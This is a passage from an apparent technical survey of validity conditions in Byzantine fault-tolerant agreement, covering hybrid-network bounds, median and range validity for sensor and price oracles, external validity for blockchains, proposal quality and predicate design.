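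The lower bound applies to deterministic protocols. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) describes an earlier randomized protocol whose expected communication is on the order of n log² n, well below n². It achieves agreement, validity and termination with high probability rather than certainty. It also needs a setup phase, and its designers proved that any communication below n² requires one.

### When nobody knows which kind of network it is

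Synchronous protocols tolerate more faults than asynchronous ones, but may break down completely if messages are late. Constantinescu and colleagues (conference version 2025) study protocols that must work in both kinds of network, without the nodes knowing which kind they are in. Up to t_s nodes may be faulty if the network is synchronous, and up to t_a if it is asynchronous, where t_a is no larger than t_s.

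For every non-trivial validity condition, such a protocol requires n > 2t_s + t_a if the nodes can verify each other's signatures, and n > 3t_s if they cannot. The condition must also pass an adapted similarity test. Constantinescu and colleagues prove that these requirements are together sufficient by giving a universal protocol. As before, the nodes agree on a list of proposals and then apply a fixed function to it. The protocol is randomized, which is necessary when an asynchronous network may contain faults.

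Under weak validity, a protocol tolerates far fewer faults if it must also work in an asynchronous network. In a purely synchronous network with signatures, weak validity is achievable for any t_s below n, so ten nodes can tolerate nine faults. If the protocol must also work in an asynchronous network when every node is honest, then t_a = 0, the requirement becomes n > 2t_s, and the same ten nodes tolerate only four faults.

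Two nodes are enough to see why. In a synchronous network, each node has to decide alone if the other has crashed. In an asynchronous network, both may be running but have their messages still delayed when they decide, so each decides as if the other had crashed. For them to agree, both must decide the same fixed value whatever their inputs are. Constantinescu and colleagues extend this to runs without delays by considering a series of runs, each with one more message delivered than the last. The sender of the newest message can't tell whether it arrived, so it decides as in the previous run, and the other node must decide the same value. The nodes therefore still decide the fixed value when every message is delivered. With n = 2t_s, the same argument applies with each half of the network in place of one node.

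The adapted similarity test also gives the price of honest-input validity in this setting. A synchronous network delivers every honest proposal, so only the faulty entries on the list are in doubt. An asynchronous one may hide honest proposals, but it contains fewer faulty nodes. Repeating the earlier count for both cases gives two requirements in addition to those above:

n > m·t_s and n > m·t_a + t_s.

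If t_a equals t_s, the second bound becomes the asynchronous bound of (m + 1)t. If t_a is 0, the second bound is the weaker of the two, and the first is Neiger's synchronous bound for three or more values. With five possible answers, t_s = 3 and t_a = 1, the bounds are n > 15 and n > 8, so 16 nodes are enough. A protocol that had to tolerate three faults in an asynchronous network would need 19.

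These results assume that the protocol violates agreement or validity with probability zero. Constantinescu and colleagues note that the results no longer hold if a designer accepts a small positive probability of failure, and they expect that such protocols could tolerate more faults.

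## Agreeing on measurements and outside facts

Strong validity is of little use for measurements, because honest readings rarely match exactly. If five thermometers in one room are each equally likely to show any of five neighbouring readings, all five match in about one round out of 625, and strong validity allows any decision in the rest.

### Seven thermometers

Suppose seven nodes each read a thermometer, and the system is designed to tolerate two faulty nodes, so n = 7 and t = 2. The five honest nodes read 20.1, 20.2, 20.3, 20.4 and 20.5 degrees, and the two faulty ones report 90. Strong validity allows the nodes to decide 90.

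Rounding to whole degrees doesn't fix this, because 20.4 rounds to 20 and 20.5 rounds to 21. Honest-input validity would exclude 90, but tolerating two faults under partial synchrony would then take 2,005 nodes, because a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree from −40 to 60 has 1,001 possible readings.

Range validity is a weaker condition. It requires only that the decided number lie between the smallest and largest honest inputs, here 20.1 and 20.5. The number need not be an honest node's reading. As Dolev, Hendin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults*, it may even be a faulty node's proposal, provided it is within that range. When all honest readings are equal, the range is a single value, so range validity implies strong validity.

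Averaging the reports does not achieve it. The mean of the seven is 40.2, and the faulty nodes could push it as high as they liked. The median is 20.4. In general, the median of at least 2t + 1 reports, of which at most t are bad, always lies within the honest range:

1. Sort the reports. If there are exactly 2t + 1 of them, the median has t reports below it and t above.
2. Suppose the median were higher than every honest report. Then the median and the t reports above it would all be bad, which makes t + 1 bad reports.
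3. There are at most t, so this cannot happen. The same argument rules out a median lower than every honest report.

A longer list only puts more reports on each side of the middle, and if its length is even, either of the two middle values works. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the bad values, so faulty nodes gain nothing by reporting 9,000 instead of 90. The guarantee fails with only 2t reports. If t = 2, for example, and two reports are near 20 and two are at 90, nobody can tell which pair is faulty.

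Each node still can't just take the median of the reports it receives. If the faulty nodes report 90 to one neighbour and −50 to another, the first computes 20.4 and the second 20.2. Both values are in range, but the nodes disagree. The nodes therefore agree on a list of reports first and then take its median. This is the Universal protocol of Civit and colleagues, with the median as its function Λ. Under partial synchrony the list may hold only n − t reports, here five, which is still 2t + 1. If the two lowest honest reports arrive late, the list is 20.3, 20.4, 20.5, 90, 90, and the nodes decide 20.5.

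### Five degrees too high

Now suppose all five honest thermometers read five degrees high, perhaps because one workshop calibrated them against the same bad reference. The room is still at about 20.3 degrees, but the reports are 25.1, 25.2, 25.3, 25.4, 25.5 and the two 90s, so the median is 25.4.

The proof and range validity still hold, but the answer is wrong by five degrees. Range validity now rules out the right answer. Even if a faulty node reported 20.3, the nodes could not decide it, because no value below 25.1 is admissible.

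The median protects against a minority of bad reports, and it tends to cancel errors that point in different directions. An error common to all the honest nodes moves the whole range, and the median moves with it. (Software bugs common to many nodes have the same effect.)

### How close to the middle

A single honest node with a broken thermometer can also widen the range. Suppose the honest readings are 20.1, 20.2, 20.3, 20.4 and 60, and the faulty nodes still report 90. Range validity then allows anything from 20.1 to 60, because the node that reads 60 still counts as honest. If the two nodes with the lowest readings are slow, the agreed list is 20.3, 20.4, 60, 90, 90, and the median is 60.

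Median validity is meant to keep the decision nearer the centre. Stolz and Wattenhofer (2015), in *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity*, require the decision to be close to the median of the honest inputs, where "close" depends on how many faults the protocol must tolerate. The exact rule, as *SENATE* (2018) states it, is to sort the honest inputs and allow only values at most t places from the middle one. Written out, with f the actual number of faulty nodes and G the sorted honest inputs numbered from 0, the decision x must satisfy

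G[⌈(n − f)/2⌉ − 1 − t] ≤ x ≤ G[⌈(n − f)/2⌉ − 1 + t].

If t is 0, x has to be the true median. With seven thermometers and two faults, two places on either side of the middle covers all five honest readings, so median validity adds nothing to range validity, and 60 is still allowed. With 23 thermometers and two faults, the decision has to lie among the middle five of the 21 honest readings, so one broken thermometer can no longer move the result to 60.

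The allowance of t places matches how far faulty and slow nodes can together move a median. In the group of 23, two false high reports move the median up by one place if every report arrives. If the two coolest honest nodes are also slow, the median of the remaining 21 reports is two places too high. Stolz and Wattenhofer's algorithm works for n ≥ 3t + 1, the usual threshold, and takes t + 1 phases. Extra nodes beyond that minimum therefore bring the decision closer to the typical honest reading.

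Some applications need a value other than the median. *Byzantine Agreement with Interval Validity*, by Melnyk and Wattenhofer, gives the example of an auction with bids of $20, $1,000, $1,200, $1,250, $1,350, $1,500 and $2,000, in which some bidders lie, know all the other bids and collude. A seller who charges the second-highest bid wants the sixth-smallest value, $1,500. Interval validity requires the decision to be close to the k-th smallest honest input, where the designer chooses k. Dolev and colleagues use the same term differently, to mean range validity on whole numbers.

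### Several numbers at once

A location has two or three coordinates, and a forecast may assign a probability to each of several outcomes. Agreeing on each number separately achieves box validity, which means that every coordinate of the decision lies within the honest range for that coordinate, but the numbers may not make sense together. Suppose three honest forecasters are each certain of tomorrow's weather, one of sun, one of rain and one of snow. The reported probabilities of sun are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0, and the same goes for rain and snow. Each median is in range, but the three add up to 0 instead of 1, so they are not a valid forecast.

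Convex validity rules this out by requiring the decision to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For points on a map, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. At every point in the hull of the three forecasts, the probabilities add up to 1.

The number of nodes needed rises with the number of coordinates d. According to Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, convex validity requires n > (d + 1)t, so two coordinates need the familiar n > 3t and three need n > 4t. In federated learning, where many clients train one model together and each sends a long list of numbers to a server, d can be larger than any realistic number of clients. Cambus and colleagues replace the hull with the smallest ball that contains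 the honest vectors. The exact version still needs more nodes as d grows, but if the ball's radius may increase by a factor of up to about 1.41, a majority of honest clients is enough.

That server is trusted and receives every report directly, so the difficulty does not come from faulty nodes sending conflicting reports to different neighbours. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Byzantine Game Theory*, point out that any trusted centre must still decide how to combine n reports when t of them may be corrupt. They add that recent results suggest this centralised problem is often as hard as the distributed one.

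### Prices for blockchains

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, cannot look up the price of Bitcoin itself. An oracle network is a group of nodes that fetch such facts from outside and report them to the chain. Dolev and colleagues note that contracts trade automatically on these prices, so a wrong price can trigger ruinous margin calls. They also rule out an empty answer, so the "no decision" symbol ⊥ used in the intrusion-tolerant protocols is unsuitable here.

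In their own protocol, which is for synchronous networks, the honest nodes agree on each node's report in turn until they all hold the same list, and then take its median. The protocol tolerates fewer than n/3 faulty nodes, plus fewer than n/6 honest nodes whose memory is briefly corrupted in a given round. Together these make up less than half the list, which is the most a median can tolerate.

An oracle network can go wrong in two places. An exchange may quote a bad price, or a node may misreport what a sound exchange told it. Most exchanges do not sign their data, so the other nodes cannot check. Chakka, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *DORA*, give the two kinds of fault separate limits. Let s be the largest number of faulty sources, and t the largest number of faulty nodes in the group doing the work. A round then goes as follows:

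1. Each node asks 2s + 1 randomly assigned sources for the price and takes the median of the answers that arrive before a deadline.
2. It signs this median and sends it to several aggregators, nodes whose job is to collect values.
3. An aggregator looks for t + 1 values that all lie within a preset agreement distance of one another, called a coherent cluster. It averages them and asks the nodes to check and sign the result.
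4. Once it has t + 1 signatures, it posts the average to the blockchain. Everybody sees the posts in the same order, and the first one counts.
5. If no cluster forms in time, a larger group of nodes takes over, and the answer is the median of 2t + 1 of their values.

| Stage | How many are needed | How many may be faulty | Where the result lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the sources | 2s + 1 sources per node | s sources | within the honest sources' range |
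| Normal agreement | 2t + 1 nodes | t nodes | within the honest nodes' range, widened by the agreement distance at each end |
| Fallback | 3t + 1 nodes | t nodes | within the honest nodes' range |

A cluster of t + 1 values contains at least one from an honest node, and the others are all within the agreement distance of it. If t nodes stay silent, the remaining t + 1 can still form a cluster if their values are close, so 2t + 1 nodes are enough in a normal round. Chakka and colleagues note that access to a blockchain does not by itself remove the usual requirement of 3t + 1. The protocol needs fewer nodes because it assumes that honest values are close and accepts a slightly wider range. The blockchain, which supplies the common order, is also an agreement protocol with its own limit on faults.

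A faulty aggregator can exploit the wider range by combining the highest honest value with t false values a full agreement distance above it. Chakka and colleagues calculate that faulty nodes can shift the result by at most the spread of the honest values plus the agreement distance. Any protocol that takes the median of 2t + 1 out of 3t + 1 values can be off by the spread alone.

A simulation tested how often honest values are close enough to form a cluster. It ran seven nodes on recorded Bitcoin prices from seven exchanges between 11 October and 10 November 2022, a period that includes the collapse of the exchange FTX. Each node used five of the exchanges. Bitcoin had averaged about $19,605 in the days before. An agreement distance of $25 produced a cluster in 93% of rounds, and $53 produced one in 99%.

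The same data cast doubt on whether the first stage's limit on faulty sources held. With five sources per node, at most two may be faulty (s = 2), and DORA counts a source that doesn't answer as faulty. Coinbase had no price in 97% of the 30-second windows, and FTX had none in 74%. Across all seven exchanges, about four were missing from an average window, which left a node with roughly two answers out of five. The median of two answers is their midpoint, and a single lying exchange could move that anywhere. The high cluster rates show only that the nodes' values were close together.

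DORA also uses "honest" in a second sense, for a source that provides the correct value. The theorem about the first stage therefore connects the result to the real price only by assuming that at most s sources are wrong. If every exchange were wrong in the same way, as with the thermometers from one workshop, the theorem would still be true but wouldn't apply.

### Trading exactness for cost

Keeping the output strictly within the range of honest values requires a lot of communication in an asynchronous network. In the usual deterministic protocols, each node has to collect 2t + 1 values in common with the others, and nodes must send every value through a special broadcast that prevents faulty nodes from sending different values to different neighbours. Each broadcast uses on the order of n² bits, so n broadcasts use on the order of n³. *Delphi* (Bandarupalli, Bhat and colleagues, 2024)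 reduces this to roughly n² when the honest values are close together, by letting the output fall slightly outside their range.

Delphi turns the measurement into a series of yes/no questions. In its simplest version, checkpoints sit at regular intervals along the scale, and each node answers whether its reading is within one interval of each checkpoint. The nodes then run an efficient protocol that gives them all nearly the same weight, between 0 and 1, for any given checkpoint. Each node outputs the weighted average of the checkpoints.

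In the original thermometer example, with checkpoints every half degree, all five honest nodes answer yes for 20.0 and for 20.5, so both get weight 1. For 21.0 only the node reading 20.5 answers yes, and the weight may be anything from 0 to 1. For 90 the faulty nodes answer yes, but all the honest ones answer no, so the weight is 0. The weighted average lies between 20.25 and 20.5. Strong validity, which was useless for the raw readings, works for these questions because the honest nodes are unanimous about most of them.

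If the checkpoints are spaced too closely for the spread of the readings, there may be no checkpoint on which all honest nodes vote yes. Delphi therefore runs the procedure at several spacings, each double the last, and weights the results so that spacings coarser than necessary don't affect the output. This works only if the spread of the honest nodes' readings stays below a limit set in advance.

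The answer may lie outside the range of honest readings by up to the width of that range, or by the finest spacing if that is larger. For the thermometers, that allows anything from 19.6 to 21.0. Agreement is also approximate, since honest nodes may have slightly different final numbers. For use on a blockchain, they round these numbers to a common grid and sign the results. At most two neighbouring values can collect t + 1 signatures, and the chain accepts whichever arrives first.

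Bandarupalli and colleagues measured the spread of Bitcoin prices on ten exchanges, minute by minute, for two weeks in July 2023. The spread was under $100 for 99.2% of the time and never above $300. They set the limit at $2,000 and estimate that a system reporting once a minute would exceed it about once in 2,000 years. That estimate relies on a curve fitted to two weeks of data and assumes that the nodes' errors are independent. The curve and the assumption might both fail in a market crash.

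With 160 nodes spread over eight cloud regions, Delphi took a third of the time of the best exact protocol it was compared with, although it was slower in small networks. When the nodes agreed on a Bitcoin price near $40,000, Delphi's answer was on average $25 away from the mean of the honest inputs, against $12.50 for the exact protocols, a difference that hardly matters at that price. When drones located a car, the average error was 2.6 metres for Delphi and 1.3 metres for the exact protocols.

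All of these distances are measured from the honest inputs. In the drone application, each drone finds the car with an object-detection program. If that program misplaced the car in the same direction on every drone, the readings would still be close together and Delphi would still run quickly, but the reported error would not include the mistake.

### Going back to the source

Nodes can agree on a false value if one node looks up a fact and reliably broadcasts it to the rest, though this may seem to take less work. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) explains in a footnote that the appointed node may be faulty, in which case the broadcast guarantees agreement only on "*some* value, but not necessarily the true one". The faulty node is like the traitorous commander in the generals' story, except that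 it sends a price instead of an order.

Their alternative assumes a trusted source that any node can query for any bit of a long record. The nodes divide up the reading to limit queries, and check one another's reports against the source. Suppose a node receives two versions of a stretch of the record, 0110 and 0100, and is guaranteed that at least one honest node sent the correct one. The versions differ only in the third bit, so the node queries that bit and discards the version that doesn't match. With k different versions, k − 1 queries are enough to find the correct one.

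In a synchronous network, this approach tolerates any fraction of faulty nodes short of all of them. Ordinary agreement cannot tolerate half because, as Augustine and colleagues observe, faulty nodes that hold half the inputs can claim the opposite of what the honest nodes report. With access to the source, an honest node can settle the disagreement by checking the source itself instead of counting how many nodes make each claim.

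The method depends on the source being correct, which the model assumes is always the case. It also suits records that don't change while the nodes read them, such as a table of financial data, but not a price that changes every second, because the nodes can't go back to the same bits.

### When token holders vote on what happened

Some questions have no source to query. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, sends disputed outcomes to UMA, an oracle in which holders of a crypto token vote on the answer. Each holder's vote counts in proportion to their tokens. Holders who vote with the winning side earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose a little of their stake.

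In March 2025 UMA's voters settled a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. They answered yes, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April.

Polymarket told its users that the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because, it said, the market had not malfunctioned. Critics called the vote an attack and alleged on social media that one large holder had used three accounts to cast about a quarter of the votes. Others who followed UMA's disputes disagreed. They said that the large holders who decided this question vote in every dispute, and had voted to collect their rewards and avoid a penalty, without waiting for Polymarket's clarification. A tally by account cannot settle the disagreement, since it doesn't show who owns the accounts or why their owners voted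 as they did.

On either account, the vote produced a single answer that everyone could read from the chain. Rewards also depended on matching the other voters, so a holder who expected the majority to vote yes would expect to lose money by voting no, whether or not Ukraine had agreed.

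## Requiring every decision to pass a test

UMA's token holders had to vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to the minerals deal because no program could check that. A program can check whether a payer has signed a payment or has enough money for it, because every node holds the data that determines the answer. Where such a check exists, a designer can require every decided value to pass it, regardless of who proposed the value.

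Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2001), in *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols*, introduced this condition and named it external validity. They wanted a group of servers to run one service even if an attacker controls some of them, so the servers had to agree on long values such as batches of client requests. They write that earlier protocols for long values could decide on illegal ones.

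In their definition, the application supplies a predicate Q, which every node knows and can compute in reasonable time. A node proposes a value v together with validation data π, typically a digital signature. External validity requires that:

if an honest node decides v with validation data π, then Q(v, π) is true.

This condition does not refer to the honest nodes' proposals. Honest nodes may all propose different values, and they may decide a faulty node's proposal as long as it satisfies Q. They can decide ⊥, the "no decision" symbol, only if it also satisfies Q. Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman (2018), in *Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience*, explain that a replicated service needs this restriction because it makes progress only when its servers decide on an actual update.

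### What a block has to pass

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many nodes keep in common and extend one block at a time. Each new block is the decision of an agreement protocol. For a simple payment chain, the predicate might check that:

- the block contains the hash, a short fingerprint, of the block before it;
- the owner of each account has signed every payment out of it;
- each account holds enough money for its payments;
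- no payment spends money that an earlier payment has already spent.

Suppose four nodes, at most one of them faulty, have to choose the next block. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 are honest, and each proposes a different valid block. Node 4 proposes a block in which Alice pays Bob with money she has already paid to Carol. The simpler of the two protocols that Cachin and colleagues give for long values, Protocol VBA, then goes like this:

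1. Each node sends its block and validation data to the others. A node signs the first version it receives from each sender and returns the signature. With three signatures, the sender can make a certificate, which it sends to everyone. Two versions of node 4's block cannot both get three signatures, because at least one honest node would have to sign both. But nobody has tested the block yet, so node 4 can obtain a certificate for its double spend.
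2. Each node tests the certified blocks that reach it and waits until it has three that pass. Node 4's block fails, and the honest nodes carry on as if they had never received it.
3. The nodes consider the proposers one at a time, in a fixed order. Say node 4 comes first. Each node votes on whether it holds a valid block from node 4, and a yes vote must include the certified block. The honest nodes vote no. Node 4 votes yes and attaches its block, but the others test the attachment before they count the vote, and they throw the vote out.
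4. Once a node has three votes that count, it enters a yes/no agreement protocol, on the yes side if any of those votes was yes. All three honest nodes enter on the no side. A yes result would also need validation data, namely a certified block from node 4 that passes the test, and no such block exists. The result is no.
5. The nodes move on to node 1. They all hold its valid block, so the result is yes and they decide that block. If a node had not yet received the block, it would find it in the validation data that comes with the result.

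Each honest node stops the double spend on its own when it runs the test in step 2. The later tests keep node 4 from bringing the block back through a vote. The certificate from step 1 only ensures that all nodes are considering the same block.

An honest node's block can also be rejected if its messages arrive late. Rejecting a proposer takes no votes from at least n − 2t honest nodes, and each honest node votes no on at most t proposers, since it already holds valid blocks from the other n − t. With t faulty nodes, the number of rejections is at most t(n − t)/(n − 2t), which is always less than 2t. For 100 nodes with 33 faults, up to 65 proposers can be rejected before a block is accepted. An attacker who knows the order can arrange for the rejected proposers to come first, so a second protocol in the paper draws the order at random after the nodes have committed to their votes. This protocol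 needs only a constant number of rounds on average. Abraham and colleagues later reduced the communication for this problem from the order of n³ to n², counting values and signatures.

### One proposer at a time

Many blockchains test one proposal per round instead of collecting a proposal from every node. *The latest gossip on BFT consensus* (Buchman, Kwon and Milosevic, 2018) describes Tendermint, where the nodes take turns as proposer. When a block arrives, each node runs the predicate and casts a first vote, either for the block or for "nil". Tendermint weights nodes by voting power, but if all nodes have equal weight, a block needs first votes from 2t + 1 of the 3t + 1 nodes to advance. An invalid block gets at most the t votes of the faulty nodes, so the round ends without a decision and another node proposes.

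Versions of Tendermint differ in how often a node repeats the test. In the version modelled in *Universally Composable Termination Analysis of Tendermint* (2025), a node tests the block again before the second vote. In *Fast Tendermint* (2026), a node tests a block only when it is new. If a later proposer proposes it again, the node accepts 2t + 1 earlier votes in place of a test, and it doesn't repeat the test before deciding. This is sound as long as at most t nodes are faulty and the honest ones test properly, because some of those 2t + 1 voters were honest and the first honest nodes to vote for the block must have tested it. Skipping the repeat test also means that a node with a working test can decide a block that other nodes accepted by mistake.

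### Payments that pass and shouldn't

The predicate for payments checks only the block and the chain before it. Suppose a caller who claims to work for Alice's bank talks her into sending him $5,000. She signs the payment with her own key, and she has the money. The payment looks exactly like one she wanted to make, so the predicate returns true at every node.

The predicate also cannot detect a missing payment. If a proposer leaves out Bob's payment, the rest of the block is still valid. If the predicate required each block to include every waiting payment, nodes could disagree about whether a block passes, because payments reach them at different times and each node has its own list of what is waiting.

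A proposer can also abuse the order of transactions. *Quick Order Fairness* (Cachin, Mićić and colleagues, 2021) describes how a proposer can profit from a customer's order to buy an asset by placing its own purchase just before the customer's and a sale just after it, usually at a higher price. All three transactions have valid signatures, and the accounts can cover them.

Designers handle omission and ordering in the protocol around the predicate. Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues build a broadcast protocol on top of validated agreement. It ensures that an attacker cannot delay an honest node's message indefinitely once enough honest nodes know of it. They also describe a variant that keeps messages encrypted until the nodes have fixed the order of those messages, so that a faulty node cannot read a customer's purchase and place its own request ahead of it.

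Another approach is to order transactions as honest nodes received them. This isn't always possible, even if every node is honest. If three nodes receive transactions in the orders (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), then two of them receive a before b, two b before c, and two c before a. Cachin, Mićić and colleagues therefore let the protocol output several transactions together, with no order among them. Their rule applies to a pair of transactions only if the honest nodes that received one of them first outnumber the others by more than 2t, the same lead that an honest majority needs in an asynchronous vote.

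### Neither condition implies the other

External validity may sound stricter than strong validity, but each allows decisions that the other rules out. Take four nodes again, with one faulty:

| Proposals | Decision | Strong validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A, A, A; faulty B; both blocks valid | B | rules it out | allows it |
| Honest A, B, C, all valid; faulty D, a double spend | D | allows it | rules it out |

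In *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020) call the two conditions incomparable, using the name "weak validity" for strong validity. Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues had described ordinary validity as the special case in which the predicate is always true. That description is hard to reconcile with their own definition, because a predicate that is always true allows any decision, so it cannot force the nodes to decide A when all honest nodes propose A.

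*Efficient Signature-Free Validated Agreement* (Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to get both strong validity and external validity. The nodes run two protocols side by side, one with each property. If the output of the strongly valid protocol passes the test, they decide it, and otherwise they decide the output of the other. In the table's upper case, the strongly valid protocol returns A, which passes. In the lower case it might return D, which fails, and the nodes then decide a valid block from the other protocol. Every honest node gets the same two outputs and the same test result, so they all make the same choice. The method assumes that honest nodes propose only valid values. If they all proposed the same invalid block, no decision could satisfy both conditions.

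If the nodes have already agreed on a list of everyone's proposals, they can decide the most common entry that passes the test, without running a second protocol.

Even together, the two conditions let a faulty node's block win whenever the block is valid and the honest nodes disagree.

### When everyone knows a valid answer

On the payment chain above, an empty block that links to the previous one passes the test because it contains no bad payments. The nodes could ignore all messages and decide the empty block every time. They would satisfy agreement, termination and external validity, but no payment would ever go through. This is the always-0 protocol with an empty block in place of 0. Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman (2022), in *Make Every Word Count*, note that external validity by itself is trivial whenever the nodes know in advance a value that passes.

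Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues added a condition, integrity, to rule out some trivial protocols of this kind. If all nodes follow the protocol, they must decide a value that some node proposed. Integrity implies weak validity, since v is the only proposed value when all nodes propose v. But it does not apply if even one node is faulty. Spiegelman (2020), in *In Search for an Optimal Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, addresses this by defining the problem so that honest nodes do not know which values are valid until they see a proof. A designer therefore has no valid default to write into the protocol. In an application, the predicate must ensure this, for example by accepting only values that n − t nodes have signed, which nobody can produce alone.

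Cohen and colleagues take a different route with unique validity. It lets the nodes decide ⊥, but only under a condition:

1. a decision is either ⊥ or a value that passes the predicate;
2. if the decision is ⊥, more than one valid value exists in the run.

A value "exists" if it is an honest node's input or if the faulty nodes could produce it. Faulty nodes can't forge an honest node's signature, so a predicate that requires signatures limits what they can produce.

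Suppose n = 5 and t = 2 in a synchronous network, and a value is valid if t + 1 = 3 nodes have signed a statement that it was their input. If the three honest nodes all start with A, then A can get three signatures, while any other value gets at most two, from the faulty nodes. A is then the only valid value, so the nodes must decide A rather than ⊥, and the predicate gives strong validity. If the honest nodes start with A, A and B, and the faulty nodes sign for both values, A and B can each reach three signatures, and the nodes may decide ⊥.

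Decentralized Thoughts uses the same idea for honest-input validity. Each proposal consists of a value and a list of n − t inputs, and the predicate accepts it only if the nodes sent those inputs and the value is the most common one on the list. So a predicate can test what the other nodes proposed instead of anything about the application.

Cohen and colleagues also apply unique validity to the problem of the commander and his lieutenants. An order is valid if the commander signed it or if t + 1 nodes did. If only the commander's signature counted, a traitorous commander who signed nothing would leave the lieutenants without a valid order to propose. Making "retreat" valid by default would avoid this but would let the lieutenants retreat when a loyal commander had ordered an attack. The protocol ensures that t + 1 nodes never sign an order of their own when the commander is loyal.

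### How often an honest node's proposal wins

If faulty nodes can win with valid blocks, a designer may want to know how often. This is the quality of a protocol, meaning the probability that the decision came from an honest node. Goren and colleagues report that the protocol of Abraham and colleagues guarantees at least 1/2. They then work out the best guarantee that any asynchronous protocol with n = 3t + 1 can give. If f nodes are actually faulty, it is

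1 − f/(n − t).

(A protocol can do better only when so many nodes start with the same value that at least 2t + 1 of them would remain after f dropped out. It can then guarantee a genuine input every time.)

With four nodes and one fault, the formula gives 2/3, and a short argument shows why no protocol can beat it:

1. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 propose valid blocks A, B and C. Node 4 is slow, and the others have to decide without it because it might be dead.
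2. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that they decide A, B and C. These add up to at most 1.
3. Any one of the three could be a faulty node that picked its own block and otherwise follows the protocol. The other two would receive the same messages, so the probabilities would not change.
4. If node 1 is the faulty one, an honest node's block wins with probability b + c. For node 2 it is a + c, and for node 3 it is a + b. These three figures add up to at most 2, so at least one of them is 2/3 or less.

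Node 4's own block doesn't help, since the others have never seen it.

For 100 nodes designed to tolerate 33 faults, the guarantee is 85% if ten nodes are faulty and about 51% if 33 are. A third of the nodes can supply nearly half of the decisions because slow honest nodes are excluded from the selection, which raises the faulty nodes' share. Goren and colleagues reach the bound by combining two existing protocols. The nodes first run one that returns the common value if all honest nodes propose the same value, and ⊥ if their proposals differ. If they get ⊥, they run the protocol of Abraham and colleagues.

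High quality limits the harm from omission. Suppose the faulty nodes always leave out Bob's payment and every honest node includes it. If each block has at least an even chance of coming from an honest node, independently of the others, the chance that Bob's payment is still missing after ten blocks is at most 1 in 1,024. High quality doesn't protect Alice, because an honest node will include her $5,000 payment as readily as a faulty one.

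### What makes a predicate usable

Every node must be able to compute the predicate with the data it has, and fast enough to keep up with new proposals. This is harder for long values. To save bandwidth, efficient protocols cut a block into fragments and send each node only one, but a node can't validate the whole block from one fragment. Rebuilding every proposal to test it would cancel the savings. For 100 nodes and a one-megabyte block, sending the whole block once to each node takes about 100 megabytes, while sending it between every pair of nodes takes about 10 gigabytes. Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues found that the best protocols without signatures still sent data on the order of the larger amount, and they designed one that comes within a logarithmic factor of the smaller.

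All honest nodes must also get the same result from the test. Tendermint is built for deterministic applications, which always give the same output for the same input. A predicate that depends on a node's own clock or an exchange's current price can give different results on different nodes. Suppose nodes reject any block whose timestamp is ahead of their own clock. Nodes 1 and 2 accept a block, but node 3 rejects it because its clock runs slightly slow. The block needs three votes, so the clock difference gives faulty node 4 control of the outcome. If node 4 votes yes, the block goes through, and node 3 must either decide a block that failed its own test or refuse and fall behind. If node 4 stays silent, the round ends without a decision.

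Decentralized Thoughts states a slightly weaker requirement. If the check succeeds at one honest node, it must eventually succeed at all of them. This allows for nodes that are behind. A node that hasn't received the previous block can't yet confirm that the new block links to it, but it will be able to later. A check against a live price doesn't guarantee this, because a value that passed at noon may fail at one o'clock and never pass again.

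Honest nodes also need valid values to propose. In Protocol VBA, every node waits for n − t proposals that pass the test, so if only one node could meet it, the protocol would never get past step 2. But an easy test may admit a default such as the empty block.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the predicate capture the property the designer wants. A predicate usually tests a proxy for that property, such as a signature as evidence of the owner's consent. This proxy is good enough for most payments, but it fails when, for example, a thief signs with a stolen key. The protocol cannot detect the failure, because the decision still passes the test. The software can also get the rule wrong, as on Holesky, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, where most nodes accepted an invalid block.

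A designer can examine a predicate by looking for a value that passes but that nobody would want. For the payment chain, the empty block and Alice's payment are easy to find this way. The designer can then change the predicate, as with the empty block, or leave the problem to something outside the protocol, such as a court that can order the money returned.

### Running the block again or checking a proof

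Some properties of a block take a lot of computation to check. The obvious way to confirm the account balances after a block of complicated transactions is for each node to run all the transactions itself and compare the results. A network of 1,000 nodes then does the same computation 1,000 times, and the slowest machine that has to keep up limits how much a block can contain.

A succinct proof avoids most of this repetition. One machine, the prover, runs the transactions and produces a short cryptographic proof that a particular program, given this block and the earlier balances, outputs the new balances. The other nodes check the proof, which takes far less time than running the transactions. Making the proof usually takes much more computation than the run itself, so the method is worthwhile when many nodes would otherwise have to repeat the run. A faulty prover can't make a convincing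 proof of a false result unless the proof system is broken. It can still fail to produce a proof, or withhold the block's contents, which the other nodes need to build the next block.

Nodes can also rely on signatures from others that have run the test, as *Fast Tendermint* does for blocks that are proposed again. If t + 1 nodes have signed, at least one of them is honest.

| How a node satisfies itself | Work for that node | An invalid block gets through if |
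|---|---|---|
| It runs the transactions | all of the block's computation | its own software has the rules wrong |
| It checks t + 1 signatures from nodes that ran them | a few signature checks | more than t nodes are faulty, or the honest signers' software has the rules wrong |
| It checks a succinct proof | little, even for a large block | the proved program has the rules wrong, or the proof system has a flaw |

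A succinct proof shows only that a particular program produced a given output. If a bug in that program credits an account twice, the proof will still be valid, and every node that checks it will accept the wrong balance. Nodes that run the transactions themselves might catch the mistake if they don't all use the same software, because a node running another team's program may compute a different balance and vote against the block.

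## Finding faults that many nodes share

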